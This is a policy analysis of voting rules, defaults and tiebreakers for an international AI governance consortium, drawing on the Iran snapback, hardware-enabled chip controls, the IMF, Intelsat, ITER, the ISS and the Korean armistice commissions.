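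In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council's presidency, called a meeting on the committee's work. Russia objected that the subject was no longer on the Council's list of business. Because this was a question of procedure, no member could veto it, and the Council approved the agenda by 11 votes to two. The members could therefore discuss the sanctions, although they couldn't appoint anyone to monitor them.

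On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Eleven members voted for it. The mandate was due to lapse on 26 September unless the Council renewed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, so the veto was enough to end it. The panel had been empty for the previous year. A week before the vote, Russia's ambassador said that his country would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", as The National reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

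The snapback specified what would follow a valid notification but left room for dispute over whether a notification was valid. An AI treaty that restored a ban after a violation would invite the same dispute. Its drafters could name a person or body to decide such disputes, or state that a notification counts as valid even while other members contest it. They would also need to make every later step proceed by default. If a ban returned automatically but inspectors needed a consensus to start work, the accused power could block inspections without challenging the ban.

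### Chips whose rules expire

Hardware might enforce a default without any action by a committee. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposal to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing, and could block computations that broke agreed rules, such as training a model above a certain size before it had passed safety checks.

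The rules would have to change as AI advanced. Aarne and Petrie suggest this basic arrangement:

1. A small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign any new version of the rules with cryptographic keys. The chips ignore a version that lacks a signature.
2. Each version expires after a set time, for example three months.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.
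4. If neither a new version nor an extension arrives, the chips lock down. In a more advanced design, they fall back to a stricter baseline that still permits some uses.

The main alternative to unanimous approval is to require *k* of *n* votes for a change. If there are ten votes and a change needs seven, a state must hold at least four to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to do this. Otherwise the other members could collude against them, for instance by adopting rules that slowed down the type of chip one country mainly used, or by forcing a leading country to share its technology. But a state that was unsure whether it would be in the majority might accept the risk, because a majority could also restrain a rival that became too powerful.

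Vetoes would also ensure that new rules reflected real agreement about danger, not just one group's politics. Aarne and Petrie even consider letting any approver stop the whole industry. They reason that AI development could affect everyone's survival and so should need the consent of all the major parties.

Critics of vetoes argue that agreement takes longer with more approvers, while AI develops quickly. They also argue that the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of risk for everyone, because it can refuse to sign new restrictions. This second point holds only while the old rules stay in force. If the rules expire and nobody can extend them, the most cautious approver has the upper hand, because it can refuse to sign anything until the others accept stricter terms. Which approver a veto favors therefore depends on what the chips do when the rules expire.

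The extension is meant to prevent this kind of blackmail, but it creates other problems. If one signature is enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Chips could report which version they were running, although a government might claim that some had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers every signature, so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions unnoticed. They leave the details to further research.

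### A baseline that members could live with

A lockdown would be a drastic default, since it would shut off AI systems that hospitals and businesses were already using. A baseline of permitted uses would be gentler. It could include any computation on a small enough group of chips, as well as uses the approvers had once accepted, such as running a model they had found to be safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take these uses away.

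With such a baseline, an expired rule would be much less of a disaster. States might not need an extension procedure, and they might be more willing to give up their vetoes, since they could fall back on the baseline if a majority adopted rules they disliked. But the baseline would block research on the most advanced AI, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept that indefinitely. They also think the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

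They describe one situation in which states might nevertheless start from a strict default. After a serious accident, governments might agree that advanced AI was dangerous without knowing how dangerous. They could then ban all large computations on the new chips and add exceptions as they learned more. If the rules could only loosen, users could accept an update without fearing that it would restrict them. But as algorithms improved, some computations the original rules allowed might become dangerous, and the system would have no way to ban them.

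### The price of a strict default

A strict default lets a member that would lose little from a halt demand compensation from those that would lose more. Suppose the rules expire every three months, and a three-month halt would lose A 10 units and B 2. Renewing the rules saves them 12 units in total. Nash's formula splits this equally, 6 each, so A has to give B chips, money or concessions worth 4 units. Three months later, B can ask again. The United States might well have to compensate China because it has most of the computing capacity, unless China's economy depended more heavily on its smaller share.

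Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous kind of hold-up. A country that secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign any update. Everyone else's chips would then lock down by default while its own kept working, giving it the lead in the race that the lockdown was meant to stop.

A loose default also allows blackmail, because the member that fears uncontrolled AI least can demand concessions from the others in exchange for a pause. So the danger of blackmail isn't by itself a reason to prefer a loose default. Under a strict default, longer intervals between renewals would give members fewer chances to make demands, but would also leave outdated rules in force for longer.

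A halt may also push members to leave. Suppose the default is a halt, at 10, but A can withdraw and cause the treaty to collapse. If collapse is as bad for each state as failed talks were in the earlier example, where the limit was 4.5, then A finds it as bad as a limit five steps from its ideal. A halt is seven steps away, so A would rather leave. Once both states know this, the alternative to a bargain is A's departure rather than a halt, and the limit is 4.5 instead of 7. B loses much of the advantage it expected from the strict default.

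Iranian officials made a threat of this kind in 2025, when they warned that Iran could leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons if sanctions returned. A year later, Britain's ambassador told the Security Council that Iran had not let inspectors into its nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The National. The inspectors lost access before the snapback clause brought sanctions back, so the clause didn't cause the loss, but it hadn't restored their access either.

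A halt would also delay the benefits of new models. Suppose a year without new models would deprive the world of 1 unit of benefit, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Halting during a dispute is then worthwhile if the disputed work has more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within the year. But the members may be arguing because one puts that chance at 5% and the other at 0.1%, and if so, they will also disagree about whether a halt should be the default. They are more likely to agree on a default before any particular method is in dispute, when neither knows whose companies a halt would hurt.

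A strict default is easiest to justify where a mistake would be hard to undo. Governments can lift a halt, but they can't recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Even so, a halt isn't perfectly reversible, because it would add to the idle chips that Davidson calls "dry tinder".

The treaty could set different defaults for different activities. If talks failed, it could stop new training but let approved models keep running, as Aarne and Petrie's baseline would. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic software while two governments argued about a training method, and both governments would have less reason to make concessions just to end the deadlock, or to leave the consortium. The leading power would still have to stop new training for as long as its rival refused to sign.

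## Weighted voting

Weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, lets a consortium reach decisions more often than vetoes do. A powerful state might refuse to join a body in which dozens of small states could outvote it, but accept one that gave it more votes than they had. Choosing the number of votes for each member is hard because a member's share of the votes can be very different from its share of the power.

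### Votes and power

The usual way to measure voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition has enough votes to win but would lose without that member. A member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Suppose A has 52 votes, B has 48, and a decision needs more than half. Only two coalitions can win, A alone and A with B. A is critical to both and B to neither, so A's index is 100% and B's is zero. B has nearly half the votes but cannot change the outcome of any decision.

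Now suppose A and B have 49 votes each and a third member, C, has 2.

| Coalition | Votes | Critical members if it takes more than half | Critical members if it takes two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98 | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C | none, as it loses |
| B and C | 51 | B and C | none, as it loses |
| A, B and C | 100 | none, as any two would win | A and B |

Under a simple majority, each member is critical twice, so all three have an index of one third, and C's 2 votes are as useful as A's 49. Under a two-thirds rule, A and B are still critical twice each, but C never is. A and B each have a veto, and C has no power. If the threshold rose to 99%, every member would have to agree, and C's index would go back up to one third.

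From 1958 until 1973, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A weighted decision required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. The Community's founders seem to have overlooked that this left Luxembourg with no power in weighted decisions, even though it had far more votes per inhabitant than West Germany.

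The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which poorly describes two rival powers. If A and B disagree about everything, C settles every dispute under a simple majority, and an index of one third greatly understates its importance. If A wants a limit of 3 on the scale from 0 to 10 and B wants 7, C's preferred limit wins whenever it falls between those two figures. If A and B always agreed, C's vote would never change the result.

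With only two members, weighted voting either lets one member decide alone or gives each a veto. A treaty that gave the United States 60% of the votes and China 40% would give China no power under a simple majority and a veto under a two-thirds rule. No choice of weights and threshold would give China 40% of the influence.

### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has used weighted voting since 1945. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the money it commits to the Fund. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, the largest share of any of the 191 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan, require half the votes, so the United States needs allies with about another third to win.

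Major decisions at the IMF require 85% of the votes. The United States is the only member that can block them alone, because all the other members together have only 83.51%. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) gave Japan 6.16% and China 6.09%, so even those two together did not have the more than 15% needed to block a decision.

Any member with more than 15% of the votes can veto these decisions, and extra votes add nothing to that veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States has let its share fall over the years to make room for new members, which also reduced its financial commitment, while protecting its veto. When the American share was slipping towards 20% in the 1970s, the members raised the threshold from 80% to 85%.

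The veto can also block decisions that the American government supports. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase in quotas, according to the IMF. The increase takes effect only after members with 85% of the quotas consent in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF (2025). The United States can't consent until Congress authorises it. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked Congress to do so, but a spending bill passed in early March 2026 left the increase out, as the journalist David Lawder reported. In May, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) extended the deadline to 15 November.

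An earlier reform of IMF quotas waited more than five years for approval from the US Congress, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. At the rate the UN's scientific panel found, AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks would double at least eight times in five years. If an AI consortium set its voting threshold so high that one country's consent was essential, a stalled legislature in that country could delay all the members.

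The IMF also shows what happens when voting weights lag behind economic change. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its share of the votes rose much less. Changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15%, so China needs American consent to get more votes. China has committed about $63 billion to the Fund in supplementary money that brings no votes, on top of about $40 billion that does.

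The Congressional Research Service reports that many observers think this frustration helped persuade China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. The United States never joined the bank. China has 26.4% of the votes, and the most important decisions require three quarters, so China has the same kind of veto there that the United States has at the IMF.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, gave its strongest member much more control. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to build and run a global communications system. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system and cast the American votes.

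According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's share of the votes in Intelsat depended on its expected use of the satellite system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added America's calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with just over 60% of the votes. New members reduced existing members' shares, but newcomers could hold no more than 17% in total, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

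Under a bare majority rule, the allies would have had no power. The agreements therefore listed fourteen important matters, including the budget, contracts, launches and the type of satellite. If the members couldn't all agree on one of these, a decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so even with their support the United States needed at least four points from Europe. At Britain's insistence, the European countries were free to vote separately, which made those four points easier to get.

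For some of the fourteen matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead with support from only Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could delay a launch or a budget for two months but not stop it. An AI consortium could copy this falling threshold, which gives the minority time to argue and still produces a decision. It could set a much shorter wait for urgent decisions.

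In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. Everyone could work out who would win a vote, so there was often little point in holding one. The IMF's Executive Board also tries to reach consensus and rarely takes formal votes. The weights still matter when no vote is held, because they affect what a member can hope to get by refusing to agree.

In return for early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and removed COMSAT as manager by 1979. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the new Board of Governors could approve a proposal on an important matter either with two thirds of the votes or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A country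 with 40% of the votes could have blocked a proposal by itself if the two-thirds rule had been the only one, but the second rule meant it needed at least three other governors on its side.

Washington accepted these terms partly because it cared most about the early choices. It wanted and got satellites that stayed above one point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries because such satellites needed cheaper ground stations. A government that expected to build superintelligence first might also care most about the early choices, but its allies would have more reason to doubt that it would keep a promise to share power later.

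Intelsat was also a consortium of allies. The Soviet Union stayed out and started a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's voting rules are therefore good evidence of how a leader and its allies can share control, but Intelsat never had to use them to settle a dispute between two superpowers.

### Who would decide in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules for a joint project to build AGI. Its author presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its approval.

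Votes are allocated by ownership share in the project. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders split 15%. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, which broadly means those that haven't trained such models without permission or attacked members. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies can't vote.

Most decisions take a simple majority. Major ones, such as choosing the values to train into the AI, deploying a model or releasing a model's weights, take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. That is the rule in the proposal's summary. The draft treaty in its appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. If all the equity carried votes, the rules would work like this:

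| | Can the United States pass it alone? | Can the others pass it without the United States? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Yes | No | The United States |
| Major decision, under the summary | No | No | The United States, any four founders, or any group with more than a third of the votes |
| Major decision, under the draft treaty | No | No | The United States, or any group with more than a third of the votes |

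For ordinary decisions, the United States has a Banzhaf index of 100%. For major decisions under the summary's rule, it needs the support of five other founders and another 14⅔ points of the vote. The eight other founders hold 15 points between them, so without help from non-founders, the United States needs nearly all of those points. Any four of the eight can block a major decision, and if the eight had equal shares, those four would hold just 7.5% of the vote. The non-founders together hold 33%, a third of a point too little to block any decision.

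The draft treaty's rule gives the other founders much less protection. If friendly countries bought the 23% on sale, the United States could pass a major decision with their votes, even if every other founder opposed it.

The United States may not need any other member's votes, because some of the equity is non-voting. Before the project sells any of the 23%, members hold only 77 points of equity, and the United States holds 52 of those, or 67.5%. If the treaty requires two thirds of the votes that exist, the United States can make every major decision alone at the start, when the project would choose a company to build the AGI and decide what values to give it. The same would happen later if companies bought nearly all of the 23%. The treaty could prevent this by requiring two thirds of all equity or by including the summary's rule about founders.

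The list of major decisions also leaves a lot to Washington. It omits starting, pausing or resuming a training run, approving a member's own run, and changing the size above which a run needs approval. A safety policy for development might restrict some of these choices, but it would need two thirds of the votes, and the draft doesn't explain what would happen if the members couldn't agree on a policy. If a model became dangerous during training, the allies' power over deployment might come too late.

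Enforcement is on the list, but the other members have only 48% of the votes, so they could never find the United States in violation without its consent. Forethought therefore adds protections outside the voting. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would split up the encrypted models so that nobody could use them without the cooperation of two thirds of the founders. If any one founder could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand would have a veto that it lacks under the voting rules. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own share of the chips.

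The founders would rarely deadlock on ordinary decisions, because the United States would hold a majority of the votes and could always decide alone. The proposal's author defends this majority as realistic, arguing that the most likely alternative is a project that the United States controls completely.

### Consulting instead of voting

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a similar American-led project with allied governments and private companies. He says the governments could decide by consensus, by majority with one vote each, or with votes weighted partly by contribution, as at the IMF.

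Suppose the existing limit is 4, the United States wants 3, and eight allies all want 5. Under consensus, the limit stays at 4. If each country has one vote, it rises to 5. If the United States has 52% of the weighted votes and a simple majority is enough, it falls to 3.

Belfield thinks Washington would worry about gridlock or being outvoted under any of the three. He expects it to keep the decisions for itself and only inform or consult the others. The decision would then be the American position, *p*A in the earlier notation. This rule is fully determinate, and for ordinary decisions it matches "Intelsat for AGI".

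The allies would still have some influence, because they could object and, if that failed, leave. The Netherlands and several East Asian countries make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Britain and Canada have many AI researchers. They might threaten to start their own project. Belfield considers a separate project a distant second best for them, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection. In the example, the United States might accept a limit slightly above 3 to keep its allies in the project, but the exact limit would depend on bargaining.

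Neither proposal treats China as an equal. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage would keep adversaries out, although the project could negotiate separate agreements with them. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes Washington would refuse to accept it as one. If China bought the whole 23% and received its part of the 10%, it would have about 24% of the votes. It could block a major decision only with allies holding more than another nine percent of the votes, and it wouldn't count towards the founders' two thirds.

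### If China joined as an equal

Suppose instead that the United States and China each had 35% of the votes and a bloc of other countries had 30%. Under a simple majority, any two of the three would win. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States and China would each have a veto, and the other countries would have no power. The results are the same under either rule when the shares are 49%, 49% and 2%, so raising the third share to 30% makes no difference if the other countries vote as a bloc.

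The rule in "Intelsat for AGI" that protects the smaller founders would do little for China. If China joined as a tenth founder, a major decision would need the support of seven founders, and the United States and its eight allies would make up nine. China would therefore have to insist on a third of the votes or an explicit veto. The proposal would then do much less to determine how a dispute ends, because either the two powers could block each other or the other countries would choose between them.

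The two countries do have equal votes in ITER, an international project building an experimental fusion reactor in France. According to Forethought's overview, the European Union has 45.6% of the votes and the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia have 9.1% each. If ITER decided everything by simple majority, the EU could win with any one partner, and the other members could outvote it only if all six voted together. The EU would be critical to 62 coalitions and each of the others to only two, so its Banzhaf index would be about 84% and theirs under 3% each. But amendments, the budget and the choice of Director-General need unanimity, so every member has a veto over them.

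Europe pays for nearly half of ITER, the international fusion project, and neither the United States nor China leads it. Those two countries have most of the computing power for AI, so no third party could have the role in an AI consortium that Europe has in ITER.

The overview also reports on a study of 266 international organisations founded after the Second World War. About 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Weighted voting is common in development banks, where members contribute money, while security organisations are more likely to use unanimity. A consortium that built AI with its members' money would partly resemble a development bank, but one that policed rival powers would be more like a security organisation, and governments would probably be less willing to give up their vetoes.

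### What the weights should measure

Governments would argue about the basis of the weights because each basis favours someone. It also affects what they do after they join.

If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would begin with about 75% of them, enough to pass anything alone under a two-thirds rule. If the shares shifted to AI 2040's figures for 2040, the United States would have 35%, China 20%, and a bloc of everyone else 45%. Reaching two thirds would then require the United States and the bloc to agree, and China's vote would never change the result. To get a veto, China would have to more than double its computing capacity while everyone else's stayed the same.

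If votes were weighted by computing power, members' shares would probably change as they built data centres, so a consortium trying to slow AI down would be rewarding them for building more. Members would also argue about which chips to count. In AI 2040, most of the chips in cold storage are American, so counting them would increase the United States' share of the votes and reward it for hoarding chips.

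Weights based on financial contributions encourage members to fund the project. They also let rich governments buy control, although existing members may refuse to let a country increase its share, as China has found at the IMF. Weights based on use, like Intelsat's, favour the countries that depend most on the system, but in an AI consortium they would encourage governments to deploy models quickly.

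Population is much harder to manipulate. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, compared with China's 17%, and is very unlikely to accept votes proportional to population. "Intelsat for AGI" allocates just 5% of equity by population.

A formula that combines several measures is less rewarding to manipulate. In 2013 the IMF's formula for quotas gave 50% of the weight to the size of a country's economy, 30% to its openness, 15% to how much its international payments varied and 5% to its reserves. A member that doubled its reserves would therefore gain little. However, the formula only guides negotiations, and the members still have to agree on the quotas.

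Fixing the weights permanently would remove the incentive to build or spend to gain votes, but the weights would soon be out of date. The treaty could instead require updates every few years, based on a measure that members can't easily change. A member that expected to lose votes would have a reason to quit before the next update, but it couldn't block the update, whereas the United States can block changes to voting shares at the IMF.

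### When majorities go round in circles

A clear majority rule can still give unstable results. Suppose A and B have 35% of the votes each, and C, a bloc of other countries, has 30%. The consortium must choose between letting AI development continue, pausing it, and slowing it with inspections.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continue | Slow with inspections | Pause |
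| B | Pause | Continue | Slow with inspections |
| C | Slow with inspections | Pause | Continue |

A is in the lead and wants to stay there. B is behind and would like everyone to stop, but it has secrets in its data centres and would rather race than admit inspectors. C fears an uncontrolled race most and would like the benefits of slow progress.

A and B prefer continuing to slowing down, so "continue" beats "slow" by 70% to 30%. A and C prefer slowing down to pausing, so "slow" beats "pause" by 65% to 35%. But B and C prefer pausing to continuing, so "pause" beats "continue", also by 65% to 35%. Whatever the consortium chooses, a majority would rather have one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

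If the consortium votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result:

- If it starts with "continue" against "slow", "continue" wins and then loses to "pause".
- If it starts with "slow" against "pause", "slow" wins and then loses to "continue".
- If it starts with "pause" against "continue", "pause" wins and then loses to "slow".

If each member votes for the option it prefers, the option that enters last always wins, so a chairman who controlled the agenda could choose the outcome. But the members might anticipate this. If the consortium started with "continue" against "slow", A could vote for "slow" even though it prefers "continue". "Slow" would then win both votes, and A would get its second choice instead of its last choice, a pause.

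A treaty that fixed the order of the votes would give this procedure a definite outcome. The treaty would also need a rule against reopening the question, or the losers could call for another vote the next day. Coalitions can be unstable for a similar reason when members bargain over how to divide a gain, but here the members have nothing to divide.

A two-thirds rule would also break this cycle, because only the move from "slow" to "continue" has enough votes. If the existing policy were "continue" or "pause", it would stay in place, so the outcome would again depend mostly on the default.

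Cycles are probably not very common. If three members with equal votes ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear in one case out of 18. When the three members disagree only about how strict to be, there is no cycle, because the middle of their three preferred limits beats every other limit. B causes the cycle in the example because it dislikes inspections more than either of the extremes. A consortium could make cycles less likely by voting on the pace of development and on inspections separately, although some governments would accept a faster pace only if inspections came with it.

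### What the impossibility theorems imply

Two famous results are sometimes taken to show that fair voting is impossible. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the first in 1951. It concerns rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles, whatever the members' rankings are. Arrow also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever every member does, and that the group's choice between two options depend only on how the members rank those two. He proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one member a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

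"Intelsat for AGI" gives the United States 52% of the votes, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense for ordinary decisions. Its preferred option wins every comparison between two options, so no cycle can arise as long as its own preferences are consistent. If China joined as an equal, the consortium would have to give up one of Arrow's other conditions.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that always choose a single winner without using chance, and under which at least three options could win. Unless such a rule has a dictator, a member can, in at least one situation, get a better result by misstating its preferences, as A did when it voted for "slow".

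Some rules are much easier to manipulate than others. Suppose a consortium set its limit by averaging the figures that A, B and C asked for. If they honestly asked for 3, 7 and 5, the limit would be 5. A could lower it to 4 by asking for 0, and B could raise it by asking for 10. If the consortium instead took the middle figure, A could ask for 0 and the limit would still be 5. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, assuming each member likes a limit less the further it is from its own figure. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to rules that have to work for every possible set of preferences.

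A consortium can have a determinate procedure despite both theorems. Majority voting in a fixed order always gives a result if the treaty also includes a rule for ties. Some procedures may still be better than others, and manipulation may not happen often, since a government needs to know a good deal about the others' preferences before it can lie to its own advantage.

When there are only two options, such as permitting a training method or banning it, a majority vote can't produce a cycle, and no member can gain by voting for the option it likes less. But if the United States and China are the only voters and have equal votes, an option wins a majority only when both support it.

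## Breaking a tie between two equal powers

When the United States and China have equal votes and disagree, the consortium can fall back on a default outcome, or its treaty can name a person, a state or a device to break the tie. Whoever breaks the tie makes the decision, just as a member with 2 votes decides when the only other two members have 49 each and disagree. China would therefore refuse a British tiebreaker, and the United States would refuse a Russian one.

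### Tossing a coin

A fair coin toss favors neither state, but both may prefer a compromise. Suppose again that State A wants a limit of 3 and State B wants 7, but that each state's loss is now the square of the limit's distance from the one it wants. If they toss a coin between 3 and 7, the loser of the toss loses 16 and the winner loses nothing, so each state's expected loss is 8. A prefers a guaranteed limit *x* to the toss if (*x* − 3)² is less than 8, which is true of any limit from 3 up to about 5.83. B prefers any limit from about 4.17 up to 7. Both would therefore rather agree on a limit between about 4.17 and 5.83 than toss the coin.

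The coin therefore affects the settlement even if nobody ever tosses it. When each state has a veto and the default is 0, the two can settle anywhere from 3 to 6, and Nash's formula gives about 3.7. With the coin as the fallback, the range is less than two steps wide and Nash's formula gives 5. B gains from this change at A's expense.

A biased tiebreaker would also affect deals the two powers reached without it. If it sided with A three times out of four, the range of deals both would accept would be about 3.54 to 5, and Nash's formula would give about 4.3. If it always sided with A, A would have no reason to accept anything but 3.

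These results assume that a big loss is disproportionately worse than a small one. If every step were equally bad, each state's expected loss from the toss would be two steps, and no compromise would be better than the toss for both.

Two governments, A and B, could toss a coin without trusting each other. Each picks a secret number and sends the other an encrypted version that it can't later change. Then both reveal their numbers, and A wins if the sum is even. The second to reveal could see that it had lost and refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty would have to count a refusal as a defeat.

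Controlling how often the two powers toss the coin is harder. Suppose a coin decides whether to permit each disputed training method, and one power submits the same method four times with small changes. The chance that at least one version is permitted is 94%. The treaty would need a rule against resubmitting a rejected method, and someone to judge whether a method was really new. A coin also gives a harmless method and a catastrophic one the same chance of approval, whereas a human arbiter could look at the test results.

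### Taking turns

The two states could instead take turns setting the limit. If A sets it in odd years and B in even years, the limit swings between 3 and 7, and each state loses an average of 8 a year, as it would with the coin. Both would again prefer any steady limit between 4.17 and 5.83. The Korean armistice of 1953 used turns on a small scale. A joint Red Cross team, with ten members from each side, helped hand over prisoners of war, and the two sides provided its chairman on alternate days ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953).

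Taking turns works best for decisions that the next chairman can reverse. If A permitted a dangerous method in its year, B couldn't recall the resulting models a year later. A state could also save its most contentious proposals for its own year as chairman. If the turn passed after each dispute instead, a state could start a trivial dispute to use up its rival's turn.

Dividing the decisions by subject would avoid some of these tricks. A might make the final decisions on training methods and B on inspections, and both would gain if each got the subject it cared about more. But they would argue over which subject a dispute belonged to. For example, a rule that developers must let inspectors watch a certain kind of training run concerns both training methods and inspections.

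### Final offers

An arbiter who tends to split the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate, just as averaging their figures would. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for players' salaries, removes this incentive. Each side submits one proposal, and the arbiter must choose one of the two without changing it.

Suppose the arbiter picks the proposal closer to its own view of the right limit. Neither state knows that view, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 7. If both states propose what they want, each wins half the time and expects to lose 8. If A moves to 4 while B stays at 7, A wins whenever the arbiter's view is below 5.5, which is 62.5% of the time, and its expected loss falls to about 6.6. B has the same reason to move. They end up proposing 4 and 6, where neither can gain by moving further, and each expects to lose 5.

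The table compares these tiebreaks with a veto, using squared losses throughout.

| If the two states don't agree | Expected loss | Where they could settle instead |
|---|---|---|
| A coin picks 3 or 7 | 8 each | about 4.17 to 5.83 |
| They set the limit in alternate years | 8 each, on average | about 4.17 to 5.83 |
| An arbiter sets any limit from 3 to 7 | about 5.3 each | about 4.7 to 5.3 |
| An arbiter picks one of two final offers | 5 each | about 4.8 to 5.2 |
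| A's ally always decides for A | A 0, B 16 | 3 |
| The limit stays at 0, as each has a veto | A 9, B 49 | 3 to 6 |

Final offers do little when there are only two options. If A wants to permit a method and B wants to ban it, the arbiter simply decides the dispute. The states could still compete by adding conditions, such as a permit with extra inspections or a ban with compensation. Long proposals are risky, though, because the arbiter has to accept the winner's whole text, including any bad clause hidden in a reasonable package. The two states would also have to agree on an arbiter.

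### A chair with the last word

On the International Space Station, the arbiter comes from one of the partners. Under NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998), a Multilateral Coordination Board oversees how the partners run and use the station. Its representatives, one each from the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada, are supposed to decide by consensus. If they can't reach it in the time required, the NASA representative, who chairs the board, may decide.

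That looks like complete American control, but the chair's power has three limits:

- A partner that objects can ask for formal consultations. Until these resolve the issue, it doesn't have to carry out the decision on the parts of the station that it provides.
- The chair can't settle questions that are not mainly technical or about running the programme, including those with a political side. They can go only to consultations.
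- The board can't change the rights that the memorandum specifically gives each partner.

The first limit protects Russia well. Its parts of the station include the module that helps control the station's position and raise its orbit, and the Soyuz capsules that serve as lifeboats. NASA could overrule the Russians on the board but could not make them use their own equipment as it wished.

While the partners were building the station, a different board, also chaired by NASA, controlled its design. Russia could appeal the chair's decisions to a committee with one American and one Russian co-chair, who had to agree, so an appeal could end in the same tie that the chair had just broken. During an appeal, NASA could go ahead with its own parts and Russia could leave its parts alone.

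If an AI consortium copied these rules, an American chair could order a pause, but China could carry on in its own data centres while the two sides consulted. China could also argue that the pause was a political question, outside the chair's power. The rule would be more effective in a joint laboratory, whose members would share much of the equipment, than in a consortium that regulated separate national industries. Russia's acceptance of an American chair is therefore weak evidence that China would accept one with real power over Chinese companies.

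### One neutral vote

The Korean armistice created two commissions of neutral nations, one with a tiebreaker and one without. The one without, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, had to check that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons. Of its four members, the US-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral as long as its combat forces had not fought in Korea. The commission could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present, so an absence couldn't break a tie.

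The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea and its twenty inspection teams were evenly split between Swedish and Swiss members on one side and Polish and Czechoslovak members on the other. In October 1953 the UN Command asked the commission to check a report that North Korea had secretly brought jet fighters to an airfield at Uiju. According to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006), the Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused to send a team. When one finally went, it found no containers of aircraft, and the base commander refused to show the log that might have revealed when the fighters at the base had arrived. The Czechoslovak side proposed a joint report saying that the planes had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss wouldn't sign it, so the commission reported nothing.

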